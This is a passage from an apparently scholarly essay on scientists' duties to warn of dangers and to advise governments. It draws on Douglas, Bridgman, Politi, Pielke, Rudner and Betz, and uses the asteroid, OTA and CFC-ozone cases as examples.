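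She is concerned with the general duties not to be reckless or negligent. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but through their own fault. Suppose a landowner burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to the neighbours' land. He was negligent if he never thought about controlling the fire, and reckless if he knew the danger and went ahead anyway. Either way, he is to blame for damage he did not intend. Some risks are reasonable, such as the risk of speeding through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital.

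For scientists, this means weighing the likely harm from research against the good, and considering the consequences of a mistake. The usual test of negligence is what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this test may be easier to apply to scientists than to the public, because scientists belong to close communities that often discuss the implications of their work.

She gives two reasons why the search for knowledge does not excuse scientists from this duty. First, knowledge does not outrank everything else. Parents do not hand over their children for chemical testing, even though controlled experiments on people might be the only way to learn exactly what some chemicals do to the body. Second, she doubts that anyone else could take over the responsibility. Scientists make many important choices in the middle of a project, when they adjust a method or interpret an odd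 result, and readers of the final paper may never learn of these choices. An outside overseer would have to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it. Scientists must therefore either think about the consequences themselves or lose much of their freedom to run their own research.

Her most striking example is the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Well before the test, physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and destroy all human life. Hans Bethe studied the problem and concluded that this was impossible. People outside the project probably would not have thought of the question, let alone been able to answer it.

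Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty of care as drivers, and that this duty does not come from the power of science. Scientists have more to think about because they can do more harm and usually work in less familiar situations. Her argument is harder to reject than the argument from ability, because it only applies a rule that scientists already accept when they drive.

Recklessness and negligence, in Feinberg's sense, concern risks that people create. An astronomer who sees an asteroid coming and says nothing has done something terrible, but she was neither reckless nor negligent in this sense, because she did not create the risk. A duty of care covers a virologist who makes a virus more contagious, but it does not oblige anyone to search for latent problems or teach children about world affairs. Gottstein and Matz therefore need a duty to rescue as well.

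### Bridgman's case against the duty

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, thought scientists had no special duty to control how society used their discoveries. In October 1945 he told a lecture audience that the government was responsible for the atomic bomb, according to *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). Three years later *Time* magazine quoted him as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

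Bridgman argued against such a duty more carefully in "Scientists and Social Responsibility", a 1947 essay that Jalloh discusses in detail. He took the supposed duty to be an obligation to ensure that society uses discoveries well. If scientists owe this to society, he argued, then society has a right to demand it from them and to punish those who fail. He did not think a free society could have such a right, because he saw society as only a collection of individuals, who may not claim one another's labour without agreement. He was wary of the Marxist slogan "From each according to his ability", which closely resembles the argument from ability.

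Bridgman also thought the duty would damage research. He wrote that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so "man can dare to accept no handicaps". He thought politicians and policymakers should control the uses of science, since they could already decide which research to fund and which industries to regulate. Ten years later, in *Some of the Broader Implications of Science*, Bridgman (1957) still held that technology gives people power and that it is up to them to use it well. By then he was calling for a new ethics to limit the force that majorities use against individuals.

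Douglas treats Bridgman as a leading defender of the exemption she rejects. She finds two versions of his argument in her 2009 book on the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether a scientific claim is supported. The strong version is that knowledge is worth any sacrifice. The example of testing chemicals on children seems enough to refute this. The weaker version is that responsibility would be too heavy a burden for science to work properly. She answers it with Bethe's calculation, in which thinking about the consequences was part of doing the physics. She also demands less than the view Bridgman attacked, since she asks scientists to take reasonable care but not to guarantee that society will use every discovery well.

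Jalloh thinks this misses what was distinctive in Bridgman, who saw science as an individual's commitment to understanding the world. On Bridgman's view, the only values that count in science are those that belong to this commitment, above all honesty with oneself. Jalloh compares science to chess, where a player who makes a weak move to teach an opponent may be a good teacher but has failed as a chess player. Similarly, a physicist can have duties as a citizen that are not duties as a physicist.

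Bridgman's life fits this reading quite well. He volunteered for the Manhattan Project, and his measurements of how uranium and plutonium behaved under extreme pressure contributed to the design of the Nagasaki bomb, although he denied any direct involvement when he won the Nobel Prize. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Before the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, he wrote to Bethe about the risk that the ocean might explode. He worried most that the ocean would survive and the public would learn that scientists had taken the chance on a weak argument. People might suppress science in response, whereas an exploding ocean "would not very much affect a world of dead men". He ranked the dangers strangely, but he clearly did think about consequences, and he objected to other people claiming a right to make him do so.

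Jalloh's defence makes Bridgman more consistent, but it also narrows his disagreement with Gottstein and Matz, who could agree that scientists, as people and citizens, owe others their warnings. A chess player who smells smoke should warn everyone in the building, even though the rules of chess do not mention fires. Jalloh expects few people to accept the position he defends at present, because it rests on an unfashionable philosophy of science and a radical individualism.

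The objection about rights is stronger, but people can have moral duties that nobody may enforce. English law does not generally punish a passer-by who lets a stranger drown, but most people would still think very badly of him. Similarly, scientists could owe society a warning even if society has no right to conscript them.

### One astronomer, then a thousand

Suppose a single astronomer discovers an asteroid heading for the Earth. Nobody else can give the warning, so the argument from ability applies fully to her. If a thousand astronomers have the same data, the danger is just as great, but none of them is the only one who can give the warning, and each can reasonably expect somebody else to call the authorities.

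When several astronomers could each give a warning and one warning is enough, they face what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Let *b* be the value of a warning to each astronomer and *c* the burden of giving one, including the embarrassment if the orbit turns out to be wrong, with *c* smaller than *b*. An astronomer who speaks up gets *b* − *c*, and one who stays silent gets *b* if any of the others speaks. If all *n* astronomers stay silent with the same probability *q*, the two choices are equally good when *c* = *bq*^(*n*−1). The chance that nobody speaks is then *q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

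If the burden of giving a warning is a tenth of the benefit, a lone astronomer always gives it. With two astronomers, there is a 1% chance that both stay silent. With a thousand, the chance that all of them stay silent is almost 10%, because each speaks up only about 0.2% of the time. The model assumes that they cannot talk to one another. Real astronomers would talk within minutes, which would help because they could agree on who will do what.

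Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, argues that responsibility falls mainly on scientific groups and that some philosophers, including Douglas, put too much of it on individuals. He develops his view through three examples of rescues at sea, borrowed from other philosophers.

Will Fleisher and Dunja Šešelja imagine twelve children drifting out to sea while three parents watch. Each parent could swim out and save one child, but a nearby boat crewed by two adults could save them all. The parents should therefore first persuade each other to join forces. Politi finds this plausible for three people who can all see the children, but in a very large group each member may feel that joining in makes no difference. Philosophers call this the problem of insignificant hands. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that nobody in such a group has a duty to contribute, while Shelly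 Kagan thinks everybody does. Frank Hindriks thinks people must join when the prospect of success is good enough. Politi takes this to mean that a world-famous professor has more of a duty to mobilise colleagues than a postdoc with little influence and an article due at the end of the month.

In Kristina Rolin's example, everyone on a beach has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but they leave the rescue to the lifeguard because more people might drown if they all ran into the water. A thousand astronomers calling the same ministry with slightly different orbit calculations would also cause confusion. Politi worries that once a few people have the job, the others will stop paying attention. He imagines a scientist who becomes popular on television and presents the evidence in a biased way. Because she is doing public engagement for her whole field, he doubts that she alone should take the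 blame.

The third rescue, from Stephanie Collins, is the model for his own proposal. Five sunbathers see a swimmer in trouble, and it takes all five to launch and crew a motorboat. Only one of them, Laura, knows anything about rescues, so she gives each person a task and they carry it out. Collins thinks a group can have duties if its members commit themselves to its decisions and act on them, and if its way of deciding does more than add up their preferences. Some members then have special duties. The others have membership duties, which may only require them to check that the person with the job is doing it and to step in if not.

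If Politi is right, a scientist does not have to work at all four levels. A few of the thousand astronomers could refine the orbit, others could work out options with engineers and lawyers, and one or two with a talent for it could talk to journalists or help teachers plan lessons. The rest could continue their research, but they would have to check that somebody had called the authorities.

Politi designed this scheme mainly for research teams, and more to align research with society's needs than to prevent catastrophes. It extends fairly easily to asteroid astronomers, who already have a warning network and an agreed procedure. It is much harder to apply to scientists in general, who have no common way of making decisions. Politi suggests that a large field could begin by adopting a constitution that sets out what its members owe. In a field without one, the most plausible duty for an individual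 is the one the parents have, to get other people organised. The atomic scientists did this in 1945 when they founded their federation. Even small teams can get it wrong. Politi cites research on laboratories that hired an ethicist to "look after the ethics part" and did nothing more.

### What researchers think of the job

Membership duties depend on scientists caring whether anyone is doing the work. In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology, for 30 to 80 minutes each. More than a third of the interviewees were at the top of their field, two-thirds were men, and four-fifths worked in the United States, with the rest in the European Union. Nathan and Hyams started with their own and colleagues' contacts, asked interviewees to suggest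 others, and then looked for people who would fill the gaps. They sorted the transcripts by recurring theme.

A sample like this can show how some scientists think about the subject, but not how common each attitude is, and the two researchers do not claim it is representative. They submitted the paper in January 2021, so the AI interviews in particular may be out of date.

The attitude that stood out most was an "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that tends to leave little interest in policy. A senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy, partly because he found it "boring and distressing". An epidemiologist accepted that governance had to happen but left it to people who were passionate about it. Neither denied that somebody should deal with the risks. A computer scientist said that people building advanced AI know someone will have to create institutions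 to control it, but "they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job". The thousand astronomers could reason the same way.

Many interviewees described their colleagues as uninterested in policy and themselves as exceptions, then discussed quite detailed proposals, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and changing what journals publish about dangerous research. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more about policy than they admit to each other, or that the people who agreed to talk may have been unusual. The second explanation probably accounts for much of this pattern, given how Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees.

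Scientists who did worry about governance often worried about a neighbouring field. One researcher, who had watched the rules on DNA synthesis develop, was amazed to find none for designing new proteins. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "Collingridge misalignment", in which the researchers who could still change a technology's direction tend to disregard their influence, while the worried researchers in neighbouring fields have little. The term refers to David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time people have developed a technology, it may be too late to reform it. This pattern complicates the argument from ability, which gives the heaviest duty to the people with the most influence. They may still have that duty, but an appeal to conscience might not get them to act on it.

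The interviewees put more faith in incentives. One pointed out that scientists who ignore the rules lose their funding. Several said technical work pays best, so the best problem-solvers do that instead of policy. A few said some people stay with the subject partly because of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

In biotechnology, self-regulation was partly a last resort, and one leading biologist complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". A voluntary consortium of companies that make DNA to order covers around 80% of orders. A scientist who helped to set it up had to overcome opposition from people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. By Feinberg's definitions, such a company would be reckless if it knew of the danger and negligent if it had not bothered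 to check.

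## Should scientists set out options or say what should be done?

Gottstein and Matz write that, as a general rule, scientific advisers should recommend a course of action only if somebody has told them exactly what the government wants to achieve and what constraints apply. Otherwise they should explain the options, with the likely risks, costs and benefits of each, including long-term side effects in other fields. If they make a forecast, they should state their assumptions and their uncertainty.

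The exception for a known goal is sensible. If a government wants to prevent any impact on land for less than 2 billion euros, finding the most reliable mission within that budget is mostly an engineering problem, and an engineer who refused to recommend one would be little help. But in the discussion after the paper, Gottstein left out the exception and said that advisers should "never say what a government should do".

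The main reason scientists should set out options rather than recommend one is that the choice is political, because it depends on whose interests count and how much risk people will accept. Gottstein and Matz also give a tactical reason. Scientific institutions often issue isolated warnings and recommendations, and a politician who dislikes one can change the subject to a benefit of the criticised policy. A minister who neglects the environment, for example, can point to the short-term economic gains. A survey of options that already counted those gains would make this harder. This argument is a prediction about how politicians behave, which Gottstein and Matz support from experience rather than data.

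Gottstein gave two examples when a colleague at the conference asked why governments need advice if they already know what they want. One was President Reagan's plan, announced in 1983, for a shield that would protect the United States from any enemy missile. Scientists had to tell him that a system could stop some of the missiles, but that stopping all of them would be too expensive to be practical. This fits the rule, since Reagan had set the goal and the scientists only reported on whether he could reach it. But their answer depended on how he had worded the goal. If an enemy launched 1,000 warheads and the shield stopped 95% of them, 50 would still arrive. That would be a catastrophe for American cities, but enough American missiles might survive to strike back, and some supporters of missile defence would have settled for that.

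The other example was a research reactor near Munich, which the Bavarian government wanted and the federal government opposed. According to Gottstein, the scientists advising the two governments essentially agreed on the technical aspects, including that such a reactor could be built. One side thought the benefits outweighed the risks, while the other thought the risks were small but unacceptable. He called these political judgements and thought the scientists had no special authority to make them.

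### Weber, Pielke and the mapmakers

The sociologist Max Weber had defended a similar division of labour a hundred years earlier, when German economists were quick to tell governments what justice required. Weber (1904) argued in *Objectivity in Social Science* that science can estimate how likely particular means are to achieve an end, and what else people value would be lost in achieving it. It can also show that people's aims conflict, but it cannot determine which aims they should have. In Weber's view, scholars could express their opinions as long as they made clear to readers, and to themselves, where they stopped speaking as investigators and started speaking from their own values.

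Many social scientists now reject Weber's position, but Hammersley (2017) argues that it was more sophisticated than they recognise and mostly sound. Weber's position is less strict than Gottstein's rule. He could have accepted that Franck's group stated a preference in its report, as long as readers could distinguish that preference from the comparison of options.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles for scientists in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. In the asteroid case they would look like this:

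- A pure scientist publishes the orbit and leaves other people to find a use for it.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials, such as how likely an impact is.
- An issue advocate argues for one course of action, perhaps a deflection mission.
- An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out the range of things the government could do, and may add some that it had not considered.

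The adviser Gottstein and Matz describe is, in Pielke's terms, an honest broker. Pielke thinks all four roles are legitimate, but he objects to "stealth" advocates, who push a policy while appearing only to report the science. Open advocacy at least lets the audience take the scientist's position into account, though how much it reduces public trust in scientists is a question for experiments.

Brokering is also hard for one person to do. Pielke argues in *Letter from America*, a memo to Britain's incoming chief scientific adviser, that a body that sets out options needs a wider range of expertise than one that answers technical questions, and will almost certainly need economists and other social scientists. He also thinks governments should tell such bodies which of the two jobs they have. Britain's Migration Advisory Committee answers only specific questions by established methods, and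 although its advice has been controversial, nobody has seriously challenged its right to give it. By contrast, the Home Secretary dismissed the psychiatrist David Nutt as chair of the government's advisory council on drugs in 2009, after Nutt publicly disagreed with the government's policy. As Pielke recounts in Research Professional News, the Home Secretary said it was not the chair's job to start a public debate about the policy.

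Weber and Gottstein both assume that someone can choose a goal before the experts look for ways to reach it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, disagree. They follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people can judge a goal properly only when they know what pursuing it would involve.

Their example is a government that wants to keep global warming below 2 °C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and energy companies respond by burning a lot of plant matter. Growing the plants takes land, which can raise emissions as farmers clear forests, and may push up the price of food. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and it might even reconsider the 2 °C target. An adviser who had only asked for the goal and found the cheapest means would have missed the need to revisit the goals.

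Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want large scientific assessments to map several paths, each with its goals, means and consequences. Researchers would be the mapmakers and politicians the navigators. After politicians had chosen a path, researchers would study the policy's effects and correct the map. Edenhofer co-chaired the working group on reducing emissions at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and he and Kowarsch say the group already used this model to some extent. Its 2014 report examined what different temperature targets would require without recommending one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that the work is laborious and that some governments would rather not have their policies evaluated. The International AI Safety Report leaves policy choices to governments in much the same way.

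### When a finding is already a decision

The options rule works only if scientists can establish the facts without first deciding what matters. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they cannot. His premise is that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question.

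We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, for instance, but would accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the problem in those terms.

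Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, with the harm that follows from either error. Some figures show how it can defeat an adviser who is trying to be neutral. Suppose a precaution costs 1 billion euros and would fully prevent a harm that would cost 100 billion. If *p* is the probability of the harm, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100*p* billion. The precaution is worth buying when 100*p* is greater than 1, so when the probability is above 1%. (This assumes that the government cares only about average costs. One that particularly feared disasters would act at a lower probability.)

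Now suppose that one in ten suspected dangers of this kind is real. A study detects 75% of the real ones, and in 5% of the harmless cases it gives a false alarm. A thousand such studies would, on average, turn out like this:

| | Study reports a danger | Study reports nothing significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| No danger | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

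In 25 of the 880 studies with no significant result, or about 3%, the danger is real. An adviser with one of these studies can truthfully tell the minister that there is "no significant evidence" of danger. The minister will then probably do nothing, so the adviser has in effect made the decision, though she may believe she has only reported a result. Yet a 3% chance of losing 100 billion euros is an expected loss of 3 billion, three times the price of the precaution. Across all 880 cases, taking the precaution every time would cost 880 billion euros, and never taking it would cost 2,500 billion.

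She did not choose the standard that produced it either. The 5% rate of false alarms is a convention, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels. A convention that works well enough for belt buckles may leave far too high a chance of missing a disaster.

### Why not report the 3%?

Three years later, another philosopher, Jeffrey (1956), replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report probabilities, leaving other people to act on them.

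Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably, but not certainly, free of live virus. A doctor might reject the batch for children while a vet accepts it for pet monkeys, and both could be right. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Under the strictest standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough. The scientist can serve both by telling them how probable it is that the batch is free of live virus. Similarly, if our 100-billion-euro harm has a probability of 3%, a government should buy the precaution if its own cost would be 1 billion euros, but not if it would be 5 billion.

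Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, since it needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to his view but would not save Rudner's account of science.

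Heather Douglas defended Rudner's position in her 2009 book on the value-free ideal. She argues that even a scientist who reports an uncertainty has to judge whether the estimate of that uncertainty is accurate enough, which depends on the consequences of error. The billion-euro precaution supports her argument. If estimates of the probability from different models range from 2% to 4%, narrowing the range is a waste of time, because the government should act anyway. If they range from 0.5% to 8%, the range includes the 1% at which the decision changes, and reporting only the 3% estimate would hide this. The adviser needs some idea of what is at stake to know which differences matter.

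Betz (2013) replies in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can always make a weaker claim. They can give the whole range of possibilities, say what follows if a particular assumption holds, or say only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. If they keep weakening the claim, they eventually reach one that is as certain as the fact that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic, and nobody needs to make a moral judgement to accept a claim that certain.

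Betz takes the IPCC's guidance to its authors on uncertainty as his model. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from hardly understanding a process to being able to give a full probability distribution for a variable, and recommends a kind of statement for each. Where experts cannot agree on a range, for example, Betz thinks they should offer only an order of magnitude. He also imagines a "frank scientist" who tells politicians which consequences of each policy are possible and which she can rule out, and says that it is up to them how cautious to be.

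This seems right as far as it goes, and it would have prevented the misleading report of "no significant evidence". But an adviser who keeps weakening a claim until it is certain can make it useless. A minister learns nothing from hearing that the precaution might save 100 billion euros and might turn out to be unnecessary. How far the adviser should weaken the claim depends on what the minister has to decide. Betz accepts that carefully hedged advice could sometimes lead to worse decisions, though he points out that critics have not produced detailed evidence that it does.

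The IPCC may also be a poor example for him. John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" scientific claims for its readers. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise thinks that, for practical reasons, advisers cannot avoid value judgements. For example, the IPCC may call anything with a probability of up to 10% "very unlikely". That includes both the adviser's 3% and 0.5%, at which the government should keep its money. Someone who heard only the words could not tell which probability was meant, and would probably find either reassuring.

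There are good reasons to keep values out of scientific findings where possible. Betz argues that voters and their representatives should set a society's goals, and that they cannot do so if a few experts have already built their own preferences into the facts. According to *Du Bois’ democratic defence of the value free ideal*, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois had two other reasons. He thought that scientists needed to keep the public's trust, and that the people best placed to use scientific information had to be able to do so.

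Inductive risk makes the options rule harder to follow than Gottstein and Matz suggest, but it does not refute the rule. In the example, the adviser could tell the minister that the precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 1%, that her best estimate is 3%, and that she cannot rule out values from 0.5% to 8%. The minister would still make the decision, but the adviser could not give this advice without asking what the precaution costs.

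Gottstein and Matz's own advice to estimate risks, costs and benefits "conservatively" is risky for the same reason. Following it, one adviser might report the 8% to avoid understating the danger, and another might report the 0.5% to avoid exaggerating it. Either way, the minister would receive a figure that already reflects the adviser's caution.

### Who chooses the options?

Even when the probabilities are known perfectly, someone still has to decide which options to list. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". A government told only that it can launch a deflection mission or do nothing will probably choose the mission, even if evacuating a thinly populated coast would have been cheaper and safer.

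Gottstein's own reactor example has this problem, because he describes a choice between building it and not building it. Social Democrats in the federal parliament, who questioned the government about the plans in the early 1990s, said that specialists disagreed about the need for the reactor, its design and its risks. Their question, printed in the Bundestag's *Wissenschaftliche Forschung an Neutronenquellen in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, also mentions a working group in the university's own physics department that had proposed less risky alternatives.

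The reactor's design mattered politically partly because of its fuel, highly enriched uranium, which states or terrorists could use in a weapon. Its scientific director was still explaining the choice of fuel and its implications for proliferation in a lecture years after the reactor started up (Petry (2018), in *Neutronen*, lists both among his topics). A minister who heard only that experts agreed a reactor could be built might never have asked about other designs.

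Values also affect the figures for each option. Suppose the 100-billion-euro harm would happen in fifty years. Economists usually count future costs for less than present ones, and the discount rate determines how much less. At 5% a year, the harm counts as about 8.7 billion euros today. Avoiding a 3% chance of it is then worth only about 0.26 billion, which is less than the precaution costs. At 1% a year, the harm counts as about 61 billion, and avoiding the same chance is worth 1.8 billion, well above the cost of the precaution. The choice of rate depends partly on how much people now alive owe to those who come later, which is largely an ethical question. Edenhofer and Kowarsch give the use of a single discount rate as an example of researchers treating a value as fixed when they ought to examine it.

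They recommend involving politicians and other affected groups in choosing the paths, making sure the paths reflect the main opposing views, and stating the value judgements openly. This would help, although somebody still has to decide whom to invite, and there is never enough money to study everything. Choosing the options is partly political, whoever does it. An adviser has less power over the outcome if the list of options is long and other people can add to it.

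### Raising an alarm without giving orders

The options rule seems at first to conflict with Gottstein and Matz's other rule, that scientists have a duty to raise an alarm unasked. They must then say what is wrong and what would fix it, although nobody has given them a goal.

The conflict is smaller if scientists ask the government to investigate a danger and leave open what it should do. Such a warning can also be justified at a much lower probability than the precaution. Suppose a review costing 10 million euros would show reliably whether the 100-billion-euro danger is real. If it is, the government can spend 1 billion on the precaution, for a net saving of 99 billion. The review is worth its price if the probability of the danger is above about 1 in 10,000, since 99 billion times that probability is about 10 million. So a scientist who put the danger at 0.1% could reasonably call for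 a review while thinking that the government should not yet buy the precaution. Real reviews are less reliable than this one, and the calculation leaves out how false alarms affect people's willingness to listen next time.

Scientists can name remedies and still follow the rule if they name several and include their drawbacks. A recommendation often adds very little anyway. Almost everyone would want to stop an asteroid from hitting a city, so an astronomer who says that only one mission could arrive in time has more or less told the government what to do. The rule matters most where people want different things, as they did with the reactor.

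The rule is harder to reconcile with what Gottstein and Matz propose when a solution that "seems necessary" turns out to be politically unacceptable. They want scientists to study the obstacles, work out ways to overcome them, and consider how to inform and educate the public so that the solution becomes feasible. By this stage the scientists have picked an option and are working to get it adopted. That may be justified if the danger is grave enough, but they would do better to acknowledge that it is advocacy.

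### The Office of Technology Assessment

For more than twenty years, the US Congress had an office that followed something close to the options rule. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology. One member complained at the time that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts. The law required the office to identify alternative ways of achieving a goal and compare their effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board.

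Reports by the Office of Technology Assessment described a problem, listed what Congress might do about it and discussed the pros and cons of each option, without recommending a specific policy. Pielke gives the office as an example of an honest broker. The engineer Jon Peha, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says this suited politicians because many members of Congress want an account of their options that they can trust, rather than to be told what to do. The National Academies, the usual alternative, he says, generally bring experts together to agree on a recommendation.

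The office was less free to raise alarms. It could begin an assessment only at the request of a committee chair or its board, or on its director's initiative after consulting the board. Its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted more independence and drew up his own list of priorities, from space technology to the effects of technology on inflation. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* judges his approach closer to the original idea of early warning, but it fit poorly with the office's other purpose of serving the committees.

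Leaving out recommendations did not protect the OTA from charges of bias. In 1984 it published a study of Reagan's missile shield by the physicist Ashton Carter, who judged a perfect or near-perfect defence so unlikely that neither public expectations nor national policy should depend on it. Gottstein later gave nearly the same answer as an example of proper advice. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the project and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile-defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. The OTA's director asked three outside analysts to review it. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage said that they too were unsympathetic to missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms was still complaining about the affair in 1988.

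Some of this was probably unavoidable, because Reagan had publicly committed himself to a goal and any study that found it out of reach was bound to help his opponents. But Carter also went a little beyond assessing feasibility when he said what national policy should not rest on. Richard Sclove, who studied the OTA for the Woodrow Wilson Center, complained instead that the office encouraged the misleading idea that policy analysis can be objective, and so obscured the value judgements that go into framing a study.

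Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after Republicans won control of both houses. They wanted a smaller government. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. Ron Packard, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, acknowledged the OTA's "invaluable service" but said that other agencies did the same work. Critics had also long complained that the office was slow. A full assessment usually took eighteen months to two years, and some came out after Congress had already decided.

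The Congressional Research Service thinks these criticisms and the doubts about objectivity likely contributed to the closure. It is hard to say how much each mattered. The office's budget had reached about $21 million a year, so closing it saved very little, but it was an easy cut for a Congress that wanted to show it could reduce its own spending. Nothing suggests that members objected to receiving options instead of recommendations.

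Congress later asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, to do similar work. The agency produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then set up a larger office to do them. In 2019 the House voted for 6 million dollars to restart the OTA, but the final budget left the money out. Congress has never repealed the 1972 law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the OTA by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council.

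## How do scientists find dangers nobody has asked about, and how often are they wrong?

A government can ask for options only once it knows about a danger. Before that, a scientist has to notice the problem, estimate its size, and work out what evidence would show that the warning is mistaken. The two chemists who discovered the threat to the ozone layer did this without setting out to look for a danger.

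Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and as the propellant in spray cans. They seemed ideal because they do not burn, are not poisonous and react with almost nothing. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of one of them in the air all the way down the Atlantic. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered what happened to such a stable gas. In 1973 he began studying the question with Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, and they published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

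### From the spray can to the stratosphere

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs would destroy part of it in four steps:

1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain and hardly react with anything near the ground, so they stay in the air for decades.
2. Air currents slowly carry them up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
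3. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide then meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

After the fourth step the chlorine atom is free again and can react with another ozone molecule. It may destroy tens of thousands of them before it forms a more stable compound, which is why a fairly small amount of gas could do so much harm.

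Several findings could have disproved this theory. If something in the lower atmosphere had been removing CFCs, the air would have contained much less of them than industry had released. If ultraviolet light had not been breaking them apart, balloons would have found nearly as much CFC high in the stratosphere as lower down. Balloon flights in 1975 showed that the amounts fell with height much as Molina and Rowland had predicted. Few warnings are so easy to test. For example, nobody could fully check the prediction of a nuclear winter without a nuclear war.

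The size of the loss was harder to estimate. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. By 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%, as chemists learned more about the reactions. A minister who followed only these estimates could reasonably have concluded that the problem was going away.

Observers did not report direct evidence of the predicted ozone loss in the upper stratosphere until the late 1980s, according to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*. In that paper's thought experiment, people who had always had today's satellites could have detected human damage to the ozone layer by the late 1950s. Most of that damage came from carbon tetrachloride, a solvent in wide use long before CFC spray cans. The damage had therefore been under way for at least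 fifteen years before anybody thought of the problem.

### Rowland goes public

After publishing their research, Molina and Rowland told reporters at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in September 1974 that the release of CFCs should end. This was advocacy, since they named one remedy without surveying the alternatives, but Rowland thought the remedy was obvious to anyone who understood the cause.

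The chemical industry attacked Rowland. Oreskes (2020), in *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, reports that some of his colleagues also objected to his activism. They wanted to keep him out of the official assessments of ozone science because his presence might make the process look biased, although the panels sometimes included industry scientists. Rowland asked what use it was to make predictions if scientists were only willing to "stand around and wait for them to come true".

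Oreskes, a historian of science who trained as a geologist, thinks scientists have a "sentinel" duty to warn of threats that other people cannot notice. She imagines a world in which Rowland and his colleagues had published only in journals. Fifty years later, doctors notice a surge in skin cancer and cataracts, and farmers report failing crops. A commission then finds the old papers in the library, when it is too late to do much.

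Oreskes's story probably overstates how much depended on Rowland, because other scientists were measuring ozone and would have noticed a large loss sooner or later. But they would have started without a theory of the cause or a decade of research into it. Oreskes also limits the duty. A chemist who can explain ozone loss is usually no expert on the laws or economics of preventing it, and should pass those questions to people who are.

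### The hole and the treaty

In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply, with the October average down by about a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted this. The chemical reactions Molina and Rowland had described should have caused a gradual loss over the whole world, mostly much higher in the atmosphere.

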